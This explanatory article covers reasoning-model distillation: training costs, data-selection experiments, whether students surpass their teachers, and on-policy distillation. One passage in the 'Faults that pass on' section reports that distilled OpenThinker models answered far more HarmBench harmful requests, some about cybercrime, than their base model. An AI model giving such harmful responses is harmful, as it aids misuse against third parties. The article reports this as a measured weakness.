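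The first two rows show the same untrained model, tested by two teams whose AIME scores differ by ten points. The s1 team's MATH-500 score for that model is also higher than NovaSky's score for Sky-T1. Gains within one team's tests are more reliable than comparisons between teams, but even those gains need careful interpretation on a test as short as AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the random seed alone produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in 20 repeated runs of nine models on small mathematics tests. When Li and colleagues trained the same base model on Bespoke Labs' published data, they got 56.7% on AIME, compared with the 63.3% Bespoke Labs reported.

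### Rebuilding the bill

NovaSky's $450 figure for Sky-T1 covers eight GPUs for 19 hours, or 152 GPU-hours, at about $2.96 an hour, a rate taken from the price list of the cloud company Lambda. The s1 team published no dollar figure, but the same rate can be used to estimate one. The last column uses the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed when estimating the cost of R1.

| Training run | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | At $2.96 an hour | At $2 an hour |
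|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 8 H100s, 19 hours | 152 | $450 | $304 |
| s1 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | 7 | $21 | $14 |
| s1's trial run on all 59,000 examples | H100s | 394 | $1,166 | $788 |

Bespoke Labs does not report its hardware or training time. Its student used the same base model and about as many examples as Sky-T1, so training probably cost about the same, unless R1's traces were much longer.

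These sums cover one successful fine-tuning run each. They leave out:

- Pretraining the base model. Alibaba paid for this, and none of the three teams puts a price on it.
- Training the teacher. DeepSeek's figure for R1 was $294,000 without its base model, about 650 times Sky-T1's bill. Alibaba has not disclosed how it made QwQ-32B-Preview.
- Generating the traces. The s1 team's 59,000 traces averaged 3,600 tokens. At R1's launch price, 212 million tokens would cost about $465, or more than 20 times as much as training s1. If R1's traces for Bespoke-Stratos were as long as DeepSeek's own on mathematics and code, the 17,000 that survived cost around $240, and the rejected ones came on top.
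- Failed and exploratory runs. NovaSky mentions several. The s1 team's trial on its whole collection used 56 times the computing of the run that people quote.
- Staff. The s1 paper has ten authors, and nobody has costed their time.

NovaSky may not have paid the $450 either, since it thanks Lambda for supporting the project with computing.

The omissions matter if $450 is taken as the cost of inventing a model like o1-preview, which is far higher. But the figure is roughly right, give or take a few hundred dollars for traces, for adding another reasoning model now that Qwen2.5 and R1 exist. A newcomer doesn't pay for the pretraining or the teacher, and needs less exploratory work because others have already done some of it. Bespoke Labs, for example, started from NovaSky's published pipeline and finished in two days.

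### Whether the ability was already there

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 examples, half of them wrong, activated an ability the base model already had rather than teaching it competition mathematics. They attribute that ability to the large amounts of reasoning the model was exposed to in pretraining. On this elicitation reading, the examples show the model that it should work at length, check itself and change course when it gets stuck.

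In the s1 team's own experiments, training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than the 50.0% from the selected 1,000 under the same test conditions. The choice of which 1,000 to use seemed to matter much more. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, and 1,000 spread evenly over the subjects gave 26.7%, no better than the team's score for the model before this training. But *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that careful selection adds little when the traces come from R1, so the s1 result may be partly due to its teacher model or to the test having only 30 problems.

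*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an explicit hypothesis with two conditions. The model must have absorbed the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and the examples must clearly show it how to use that knowledge. After fine-tuning on just 817 problems, the same Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1% on AIME. Its score on a Chinese mathematics competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the training data contained no Chinese problems.

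Their best evidence comes from changing the base model. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba pretrained it on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, 47 points below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Because the examples were identical, nearly all of that gap must come from differences between the models before this training.

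The figure of 817 examples slightly understates the effort involved. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, removed the ones that a small Qwen model could solve, then kept those that even R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student often got wrong. R1, other models and human experts supplied solutions, and all the authors helped analyse them. In a separate test with 500 problems, training on the best-written solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

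To see what the models could do without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues gave each one up to 128 tries at olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. One answer from the fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 tries from the same model before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight tries, gained almost nothing from the traces. So the traces mostly helped models reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally. That is still very useful, because outside a test nobody tells the user which of 16 answers is correct.

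The same researchers got these gains with LoRA, adjusting less than 5% of the parameters. They take this as a sign that the student model isn't acquiring much new knowledge.

### Structure or content

If the examples only demonstrate a way of working, it should hardly matter whether their facts are right. Li and colleagues tested this by damaging 4,618 correct QwQ traces in various ways and training a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests. The last column shows how much of the 9.6-point gain from undamaged traces remained.

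| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7 | – |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
| Different traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | None |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
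| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | None |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 | None |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | None |

The order of the reasoning steps in the training traces mattered far more than whether the steps were correct. Student models trained on fully shuffled traces learned the style of reasoning but not the method. They still wrote long responses with phrases typical of reasoning, but more than 92% of those responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

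The phrases themselves seem to be a by-product of how the student reasons. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that students trained on a small number of traces outperform models trained by reinforcement learning alone from the same base, and use many more human-sounding expressions and logical connectives. But in the Berkeley experiment, removing every sentence with such expressions left about two thirds of the gain. The student probably needs the sequence of trying something, noticing a problem and going back, regardless of how the trace words it.

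Li and colleagues go too far when they call the effect of content minimal. Training on wrong answers removed a third of the gain, and a student trained with all digits randomized could barely do mathematics, presumably because it had learned to write random digits. Differences of a few points may be noise, since removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences appeared to do more harm (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9). Replacing steps with ones from other problems damages content as well as structure, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

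Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) interpret the wrong-answer result less favourably in *RLKD*, arguing that students can imitate the look of reasoning without learning to reason. A trace records only the path the teacher took, not the alternatives at each step, so a student trained to predict its tokens may just memorise paths. The researchers propose reinforcement learning that rewards the student for picking the same sub-problems as the teacher, in the same order.

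### What elicitation leaves unexplained

If distillation only elicits abilities the base model already has, the student should never solve a problem that its base model can't, however many attempts both get. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student is a counterexample. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares it with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with a version of that base trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the base more accurate on problems it could already solve, while distillation let the student solve new ones, which the researchers attribute to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

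*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers a different explanation. DeepSeek's large collection of traces could easily have contained mathematics new to the student model. To separate the effect of new knowledge from that of reasoning patterns, the researchers trained another student on the patterns alone, in a way designed to add no knowledge. It became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow. If this explanation is right, both sides are partly correct, because a small set of traces draws out abilities the student already has, while a very large set also adds knowledge.

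The limits of small training sets also appear within a single contest. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* sorts the 2024 AIME questions by difficulty. Between 500 and 1,000 traces in R1's style were enough for the medium questions, whatever branch of mathematics the traces came from, but not for the hard ones. Given several attempts, the cheaply trained models could solve as many questions as R1, but they were much less accurate in a single attempt because they went wrong during long explorations and calculations.

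The change of teacher in s1 also fits poorly with the simplest version of the elicitation reading. Only the traces changed, while the base model, questions and training procedure stayed the same. Yet the score on the 2025 AIME, which took place after s1's release, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. If a thousand examples only switched on a latent skill, almost any competent teacher should have been enough. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7, a closed model from Anthropic, and got worse results than with R1. LIMO's second condition can explain this, since R1 may write better demonstrations. But a hypothesis is hard to refute if every success can be attributed to good examples and every failure to bad examples or a weak base model.

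The base model matters about as much as the teacher in spreading ability from one open model to many. Training a strong base model on a thousand good traces, for about $20 of computing, makes it much more reliable on problems already within its reach. Small models have less ability for such training to bring out. Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter student, trained on the same 17,000 R1 traces as the company's larger student, solved 20.0% of the AIME problems, up from 10.0%. In DeepSeek's own tests, its student of that size solved 43.3%, helped by far more examples and a base model specialised in mathematics.

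## What decides how much a student learns

Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and s1 differed in their questions, teachers and checks, so comparing them reveals little about which ingredient mattered. Bespoke Labs then joined researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions in OpenThoughts, a project that tested the ingredients one at a time. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's releases. The later conference version, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments.

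In most of the experiments, the team built a set of 31,600 questions with traces, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The team varied one stage of the process at a time and kept the best option before moving on to the next. R1 wrote the traces in every stage except the last, which compared teachers. A set of R1's traces cost about $300 through DeepSeek's API. The team removed training questions that closely resembled test questions, and did not use four other tests, including the 2025 AIME, until the experiments were over.

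One weakness of the plan is that the team chose its questions and filters while R1 was the teacher and did not revisit them after switching to another teacher.

### Choosing the questions

The team tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Training on R1's answers to puzzles from Code Golf, a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program, raised the student's average on the eight tests from 31.2 to 38.8. Training on the same number of R1's answers to database questions instead lowered it to 21.6. So a strong teacher can make a student worse when the questions are poor. It hardly mattered whether people or a language model had written the questions, as the best source of each kind gave mathematics scores of 58.5 and 58.8.

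The table shows the stages for programming questions.

| Stage | Option kept | Student's average | Another option | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Code Golf | 38.8 | Database questions | 21.6 |
| Mixing | Best two sources | 41.3 | Best 16 sources | 36.4 |
| Filtering | Questions GPT-4o-mini rated hardest | 43.0 | Questions GPT-4o-mini answered at greatest length | 40.8 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |

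Adding more sources for variety did not help, because each extra source was worse than those already in the mix. Using hard questions did help. For mathematics and science, having GPT-4.1-mini answer every question and keeping those with the longest answers worked better than asking a model to judge difficulty.

Training on one subject also changed the student's scores in the others, sometimes for the worse. Training on the best set of mathematics questions lowered the student's average on the three coding tests from 17.3 to 12.4, while programming questions raised its science scores. A developer who wants a student that can program therefore needs programming traces.

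### Repeated answers and unchecked ones

A teacher can answer the same question many times, and each attempt gives a different trace. Guha and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed and compared one, four and 16 answers per question. For science, training on 16 answers per question gave an average score of 36.2, compared with 35.5 for one answer each to 16 times as many questions. This is convenient because good questions are scarce, while developers can pay for more answers from a teacher. The project's final training set has about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each, or 1.2 million examples.

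The OpenThoughts team found no filter that clearly beat keeping every answer, so it kept them all. DeepSeek, NovaSky and Bespoke Labs had all discarded answers that failed a check. The OpenThoughts team generated 63,200 answers to its mathematics questions and compared ways of choosing half of them. The student averaged 41.6 when trained on a random half and 40.0 when trained on a half that a GPT model had verified. Dropping traces with long paragraphs, as DeepSeek had also done, cut the student's coding average from 14.9 to 5.7.

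The advice to skip verification may only suit small students. When the team retrained its first models without verification, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 41.9 to 45.0, but the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.5 to 62.1.

### Whether the best scorer is the best teacher

Guha and colleagues report that models with better scores are not necessarily better teachers. Their main evidence comes from QwQ-32B, the full release of the Alibaba model whose preview was used to train Sky-T1. The students learned from each teacher's answers to the same programming questions.

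| Teacher | Teacher's own average, 12 tests | Student's average, 8 tests | Student's coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 27.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 29.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 29.0 | 0.5 |

QwQ and R1 are close in ability, though the team calls QwQ the weaker teacher. QwQ scored higher on six of the 12 tests, R1 on five, and they tied on one. R1's advantage comes mostly from science, where it scored 92.3 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, against QwQ's 69.9. R1's student also did better at science than QwQ's (46.5 against 44.6). This looks more like students picking up their teachers' particular strengths than a weak teacher beating a strong one.

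The results for Claude 3.7 are somewhat better evidence for the claim. Claude scored 80.8 on GPQA Diamond in the team's tests and R1 scored 73.7, but a student trained on Claude's answers to the s1 questions scored only 51.5 on that test, compared with 63.6 for a student trained on R1's answers. However, Claude was much worse than R1 at AIME problems, and a large part of s1 is competition mathematics.

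A shared origin might also explain QwQ's success, because QwQ and the student are both Qwen models. The team also trained a Llama student, but only on QwQ's traces, so that run can't show whether the shared origin mattered. The experiments do suggest that a developer should train a few cheap trial students before paying for a million traces from one teacher.

### Four releases

The project counts Bespoke-Stratos as its first release. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter student from each one, as Guha and colleagues measured them:

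| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The last two sets are nearly the same size, so most of the gain between them comes from better questions and the new teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts2-1M was the first to match DeepSeek's student of the same size using only public reasoning data.

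The OpenThoughts paper overstates its model's lead over DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on GPQA Diamond. The abstract gives a lead of 20.5 points, based on a score of 33.2 for DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek had reported 49.1, and an appendix to the OpenThoughts paper gives 48.8, averaged over 43 runs. With either figure, the lead shrinks to about five points. This correction doesn't affect the leads of 15.3 points on the 2025 AIME and 17.2 on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

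More data kept helping, but each example helped less. The team trained students on ever larger parts of OpenThoughts3 and measured them on LiveCodeBench:

| Examples | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.4 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 |
| 30,000 | 46.1 |
| 100,000 | 43.5 |
| 300,000 | 48.0 |
| 1 million | 55.4 |

Between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, each extra point of accuracy took about 1,200 more examples, compared with about 104,000 between 30,000 and a million. Accuracy dipped at 100,000 examples, but the drop came entirely from easy problems, and accuracy on medium and hard ones kept rising. Among the other tests, MATH-500 scores were close to their limit at the largest dataset sizes, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, barely changed with more data.

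Before any of this training, the student scored 36.2 on the same problems, so training on a thousand traces made it worse at coding. A thousand traces were enough to turn a 32-billion-parameter model into s1, at least for mathematics, but a student this small seems to need about 10,000 before its coding improves at all.

This work costs far more than $450. Generating the final dataset with QwQ took 22,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or $44,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. Training the 7-billion-parameter model once took another 25,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older and cheaper chip.

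### Traces that outlast their teacher

Only one group has to pay the $44,000. Traces are text files, so once somebody publishes them, other developers can train on them without running the teacher, even after its developer has withdrawn it.

Hugging Face's Open R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 in the open, more or less matched DeepSeek's own student with fewer than half as many examples. The project released 350,000 traces in a collection called Mixture-of-Thoughts. Its 7-billion-parameter student, OpenR1-Distill-7B, averaged 47.2 on the 12 tests that Guha and colleagues ran. DeepSeek's student, built on the same Qwen mathematics model with 800,000 examples, averaged 42.9, or about 44 after correcting its GPQA score. Hugging Face's student did better in science and mathematics, while DeepSeek's did better on LiveCodeBench (34.5 against 30.7 on the recent problems).

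Other projects build on these collections. OpenThoughts2-1M contains 600,000 verified samples from another Open R1 collection, OpenR1-Math. For *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (December 2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues took QwQ's traces from OpenThoughts3 and R1's from a collection called AceReason. They trained two Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released after R1, on the R1 traces. They also reused AceReason's questions with a newer teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so a good collection of questions can stay useful even when its answers are out of date.

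### Small students and long traces

Students of different sizes learn best from different traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of each student learned from the long traces of QwQ-32B-Preview. The other learned from the short solutions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. In a second comparison, both versions learned from ordinary chat models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The Qwen students' averages on five mathematics tests were:

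| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Training on long traces helped models with 7 billion or more parameters and hurt smaller ones. The 3-billion-parameter student scored highest, at 45.9, when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions.

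The researchers suspect that small students lack the knowledge to follow a long argument. Long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size, which fits that explanation.

A student with fewer than 3 billion parameters can apparently learn from long traces if it gets enough of them and starts with the right knowledge, so 3 billion is not a fixed threshold. Griot and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter student and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter one both learned from hundreds of thousands of long traces, while 7,500 was too few.

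Longer reasoning traces clearly helped a 7-billion-parameter student. In another OpenThoughts experiment, cutting the passages where the teacher reconsidered its work reduced the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score from 51.4 to 26.3. This crude cut also removed most of the other reasoning. But dropping every example with more than 8,192 tokens, which left the remaining traces intact, still lowered the average score to 42.3, although part of that loss came from having fewer examples.

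### Which sentences come from the teacher

These experiments compare scores. Liu and colleagues looked inside the students' answers and tried to work out where each sentence came from. They had a distilled student solve new problems, split its responses into sentences, and measured how probable each sentence was according to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n tokens:

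p = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Taking the mean keeps long sentences from looking improbable just because they are long. The researchers then sorted the sentences into four groups, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Group | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Student's | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
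| Boosted | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

A boosted sentence is one that both models would occasionally have written before distillation, and that distillation made much more likely. Calling a sentence the teacher's means that the teacher was considerably more likely to write it than the old student was, though the old student might also have written it.

In DeepSeek's distilled students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher's sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. The teacher's sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the problem and plans its approach. They were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. This complicates the elicitation reading behind LIMO, because some of the old habits that training brings out in small models are bad.

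Easy problems could have explained the link with correct answers, so the researchers tested the link by using it to choose training data. From several answers to each question, they picked the one with the most teacher sentences. Students trained on these picks scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on random picks, and students trained on the answers with the fewest teacher sentences did worst. This is decent evidence that students learn the teacher's way of reasoning. The researchers mostly worked with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and leave open whether the result holds for larger ones.

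### Faults that pass on

Students copy their teachers' faults as well as their strengths. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the third teacher in the OpenThoughts comparison, matched R1 on the 2024 AIME but scored close to zero on coding. It often left out the marks that show where a program begins, so the checking software rejected its answers. Its student also scored close to zero on coding, almost certainly for the same reason.

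Bad reasoning behind a correct answer is harder to see than a formatting fault. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation improved student models' accuracy on medical questions while more of their individual reasoning steps became wrong. Among the steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, the share with errors rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. Most developers filter traces by checking final answers, which would not reveal this problem.

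Distilled students can also be brittle. Guha and colleagues tested them on several versions of simple word problems. The numbers might change between versions, but the method of solution stayed the same. OpenThinker-32B solved two of the versions almost every time and another almost never. The success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less.

Distillation can also weaken a model's safety training, which bears directly on misuse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful response to 14.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, some of them about cybercrime. The three OpenThinker students built on it, in order of release, did so for 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5%. Nobody had tried to remove the safety training, but the last student's 1.2 million training examples included no safety examples.

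### Whether a student can pass its teacher

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* gives separate results for the student and for both leading teachers, which shows how far imitation alone got at this size:

| Model | Average, 12 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 53.7 |
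| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.3 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 31.0 |

OpenThinker3-7B reached 85% of QwQ's score on the 2025 AIME but only 70% of its score on CodeElo, a test of competitive programming. DeepSeek's students also fell further behind their teacher in code than in mathematics.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a teacher imposes a ceiling on its students. The argument is that the training loss falls as the student's predictions approach the teacher's text, and nothing in it rewards the student for finding something better. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) provides an example in Nvidia's LN-Ultra, which came close to R1 after supervised training on traces but did not exceed it.

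A student can outperform its teacher, though, because developers can train it on only the teacher's better answers. That may have helped DeepSeek's base model slightly outperform the checkpoint that taught it. The OpenThoughts team found a much larger effect when training a student to label US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 answered 2,000 examples five times each, and the team kept the answers that agreed with the majority. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these got 81.9% right on new cases, up from 27.1% before training and compared with 73.9% for R1.

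That training set used no human labels, and the improvement came from voting. If each of R1's five answers were independently right 73.9% of the time, and every wrong answer were the same, the majority would be right about 88% of the time. Real mistakes tend to repeat, so the true figure is lower, but it can still exceed 73.9%. Using expert labels to choose the answers instead brought the student only to 82.8%. This was one narrow classification task, with plenty of training examples from the same source as the test, and it is not evidence that imitation can make a general programming model better than its teacher.

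In principle, reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher, because the student is rewarded for solving problems instead of matching the teacher's text. It works better after distillation because, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes, it needs a model that already solves some of the problems.

Two later projects took DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and added reinforcement learning. The figures are from the OpenThoughts team's tests:

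| Model | Training added | Average, 12 tests | AIME 2024 | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 42.9 | 51.3 | 19.9 |
| AceReason-7B | Reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 71.0 | 32.9 |
| Skywork-7B | Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 68.3 | 37.0 |

Both gained a lot but remained well short of R1's 65.3. OpenThinker3-7B, trained by imitation alone, averaged slightly higher than either, so at this size better traces helped about as much as reinforcement learning.

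Some larger students surpassed their teachers after reinforcement learning. LN-Ultra overtook R1 once Nvidia added this step, and achieved the highest GPQA score of any open model at the time. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model first learned from the traces of R1's May 2025 update and then went through reinforcement learning. It beat that teacher on every competitive programming test in the paper, which counted only problems published after the student's training data ended. Competition problems suit reinforcement learning especially well because they come with tests that a computer can run. In competitive programming, at least, a developer can use an open teacher and reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model that outperforms the teacher.

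### More than one generation

No published experiment appears to measure reasoning skill across two or more generations of students while comparing each student with one that learned directly from the original teacher.

The nearest case of a student learning from an already distilled model is a by-product of another comparison. Li, Yue and colleagues also trained their 3-billion-parameter students on traces from a model they call DeepSeek-R1-32B. Judging by its size, this must be the Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so the new students are two generations removed from R1. The Qwen student averaged 33.5, compared with 40.3 after learning from QwQ's preview, and the Llama student averaged 33.3, compared with 32.5. The researchers did not train the same students on R1's own traces, so it is unknown how much of either result is due to the extra generation.

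A second round of training can improve a student if it uses a new teacher, but training the student on its own outputs is riskier. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 34.7 on LiveCodeBench. Its score fell to 19.8 after it was trained again on its own outputs, but rose to 38.3 when it was instead trained on 40,000 examples from gpt-oss-120B.

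Longer chains exist for things other than reasoning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a harmless trait through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After a large drop at the first step, the trait faded slowly. Its strength relative to the original teacher at generation n was roughly

s(n) = 0.575 × (n/10)^(−0.105)

which gives 0.575 at generation ten. Each doubling of the chain's length costs about 7%, so if the trend continued, 0.51 would remain after 30 generations. Every student in the chain started from the same base model, however, and this kind of transfer may fail between different ones. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears.

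According to *Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018), accuracy in image recognition usually rises for the first few generations of students, then levels off and falls. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) gives equations for how reliability and the tendency to refuse requests change along a chain of ever smaller students, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure reasoning.

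Developers can also strengthen a student before it teaches. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning to teach one of DeepSeek's students of the same size. Most developers have little reason to build long distillation chains, because R1's and QwQ's traces are available to download and any new student can learn directly from the original teacher.

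## What open weights give a distiller that an API withholds

Nobody restricts what a distiller can get from a downloaded teacher, but the owner of a closed model decides what its API returns. The table compares the two situations, using R1 as the open teacher.

| | Downloaded weights (R1) | API of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Complete | Often a summary or nothing |
| Token probabilities | For any text | Only those the API returns |
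| Volume | Limited by hardware | Limited by price and account limits |
| Permission to distil | The MIT licence gives it | Terms of service can refuse it |
| Monitoring | None | The developer can inspect the traffic |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | The developer can close the account |

An API can expose a model's full reasoning trace, as DeepSeek's own API did for R1. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of the strongest closed models already hide the full trace or replace it with a shorter summary.

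Buying as many output tokens as DeepSeek used to train its students would have cost about $9,400 at R1's launch price and $258,000 at o1's, and OpenAI would still have withheld o1's reasoning traces. Running a downloaded teacher also costs money (the OpenThoughts team needed 22,000 GPU-hours), but no seller can raise the price or cap the volume.

A developer can publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids training on the model's outputs, but would have little chance of noticing a breach.

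### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation depends on token probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares trace distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, but a single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which step went wrong.

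On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with a score for every token:

1. The student answers a question, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads that answer without writing anything, and the software records the probability that the teacher would have given to each of the same tokens.
3. The software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's, token by token.
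4. Training makes a token less likely if the difference is positive and more likely if it is negative.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

With x for the question and yₜ for the student's token at position t, the difference is

dₜ = ln p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − ln p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the token's advantage, the same quantity that GRPO calculates for a whole attempt, is −dₜ. The expected value of dₜ over the student's own choices is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models agree and otherwise positive, although dₜ can be negative for a single token.

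Suppose the student works out 2 + 3 × 4 by adding first, and arrives at 20 instead of 14. The two models might rate four of the tokens in its answer like this (the numbers are invented):

| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Difference dₜ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.405 | +0.405 |
| add | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.639 | −2.639 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
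| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the correction falls on "add", where the student's reasoning went wrong. The wrong final answer isn't penalised, because the teacher would also predict 20 after that beginning. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern in a real example. A small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and its teacher penalised the words that began the mistaken reasoning but not the final answer.

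On-policy distillation can only reward tokens the student writes, so it can't reinforce a teacher's approach that the student never tries. Developers therefore usually start with trace distillation, which can introduce new approaches, and then switch to on-policy distillation. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* describes the usual pairing, in which trace distillation compares the models on the teacher's text using forward KL, and on-policy distillation compares them on the student's text using reverse KL.

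### Why it needs the teacher's probabilities

Step 2 requires the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's words. An API that returns only text can't supply them, because its replies show only what the teacher itself would write. A closed model can still grade a finished answer, but that goes back to a single score per attempt. With the weights, anyone can run the student's text through the teacher once and read off every probability. This takes much less compute than generating text with the teacher, and it also works on unfinished answers.

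The owner of a closed model could sell these probabilities, but doing so would help its imitators. Even with an open teacher, the subtraction is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which favours students from the teacher's own family.

### What it costs

The best-known figures come from the Qwen team's technical report on its Qwen3 models, as quoted by Thinking Machines Lab. The team first trained a student by trace distillation, then tried two ways of improving it:

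| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced better scores than the alternative with a tenth of the computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation would cost $3,600 and the alternative would cost $35,840. Neither figure includes the first stage or the training of the teacher.

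Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the experiment on Tinker, its training service. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on QwQ's answers to 400,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 questions, raised that to 70%. The company extrapolated that trace distillation alone would need about 2 million questions to reach the same score.

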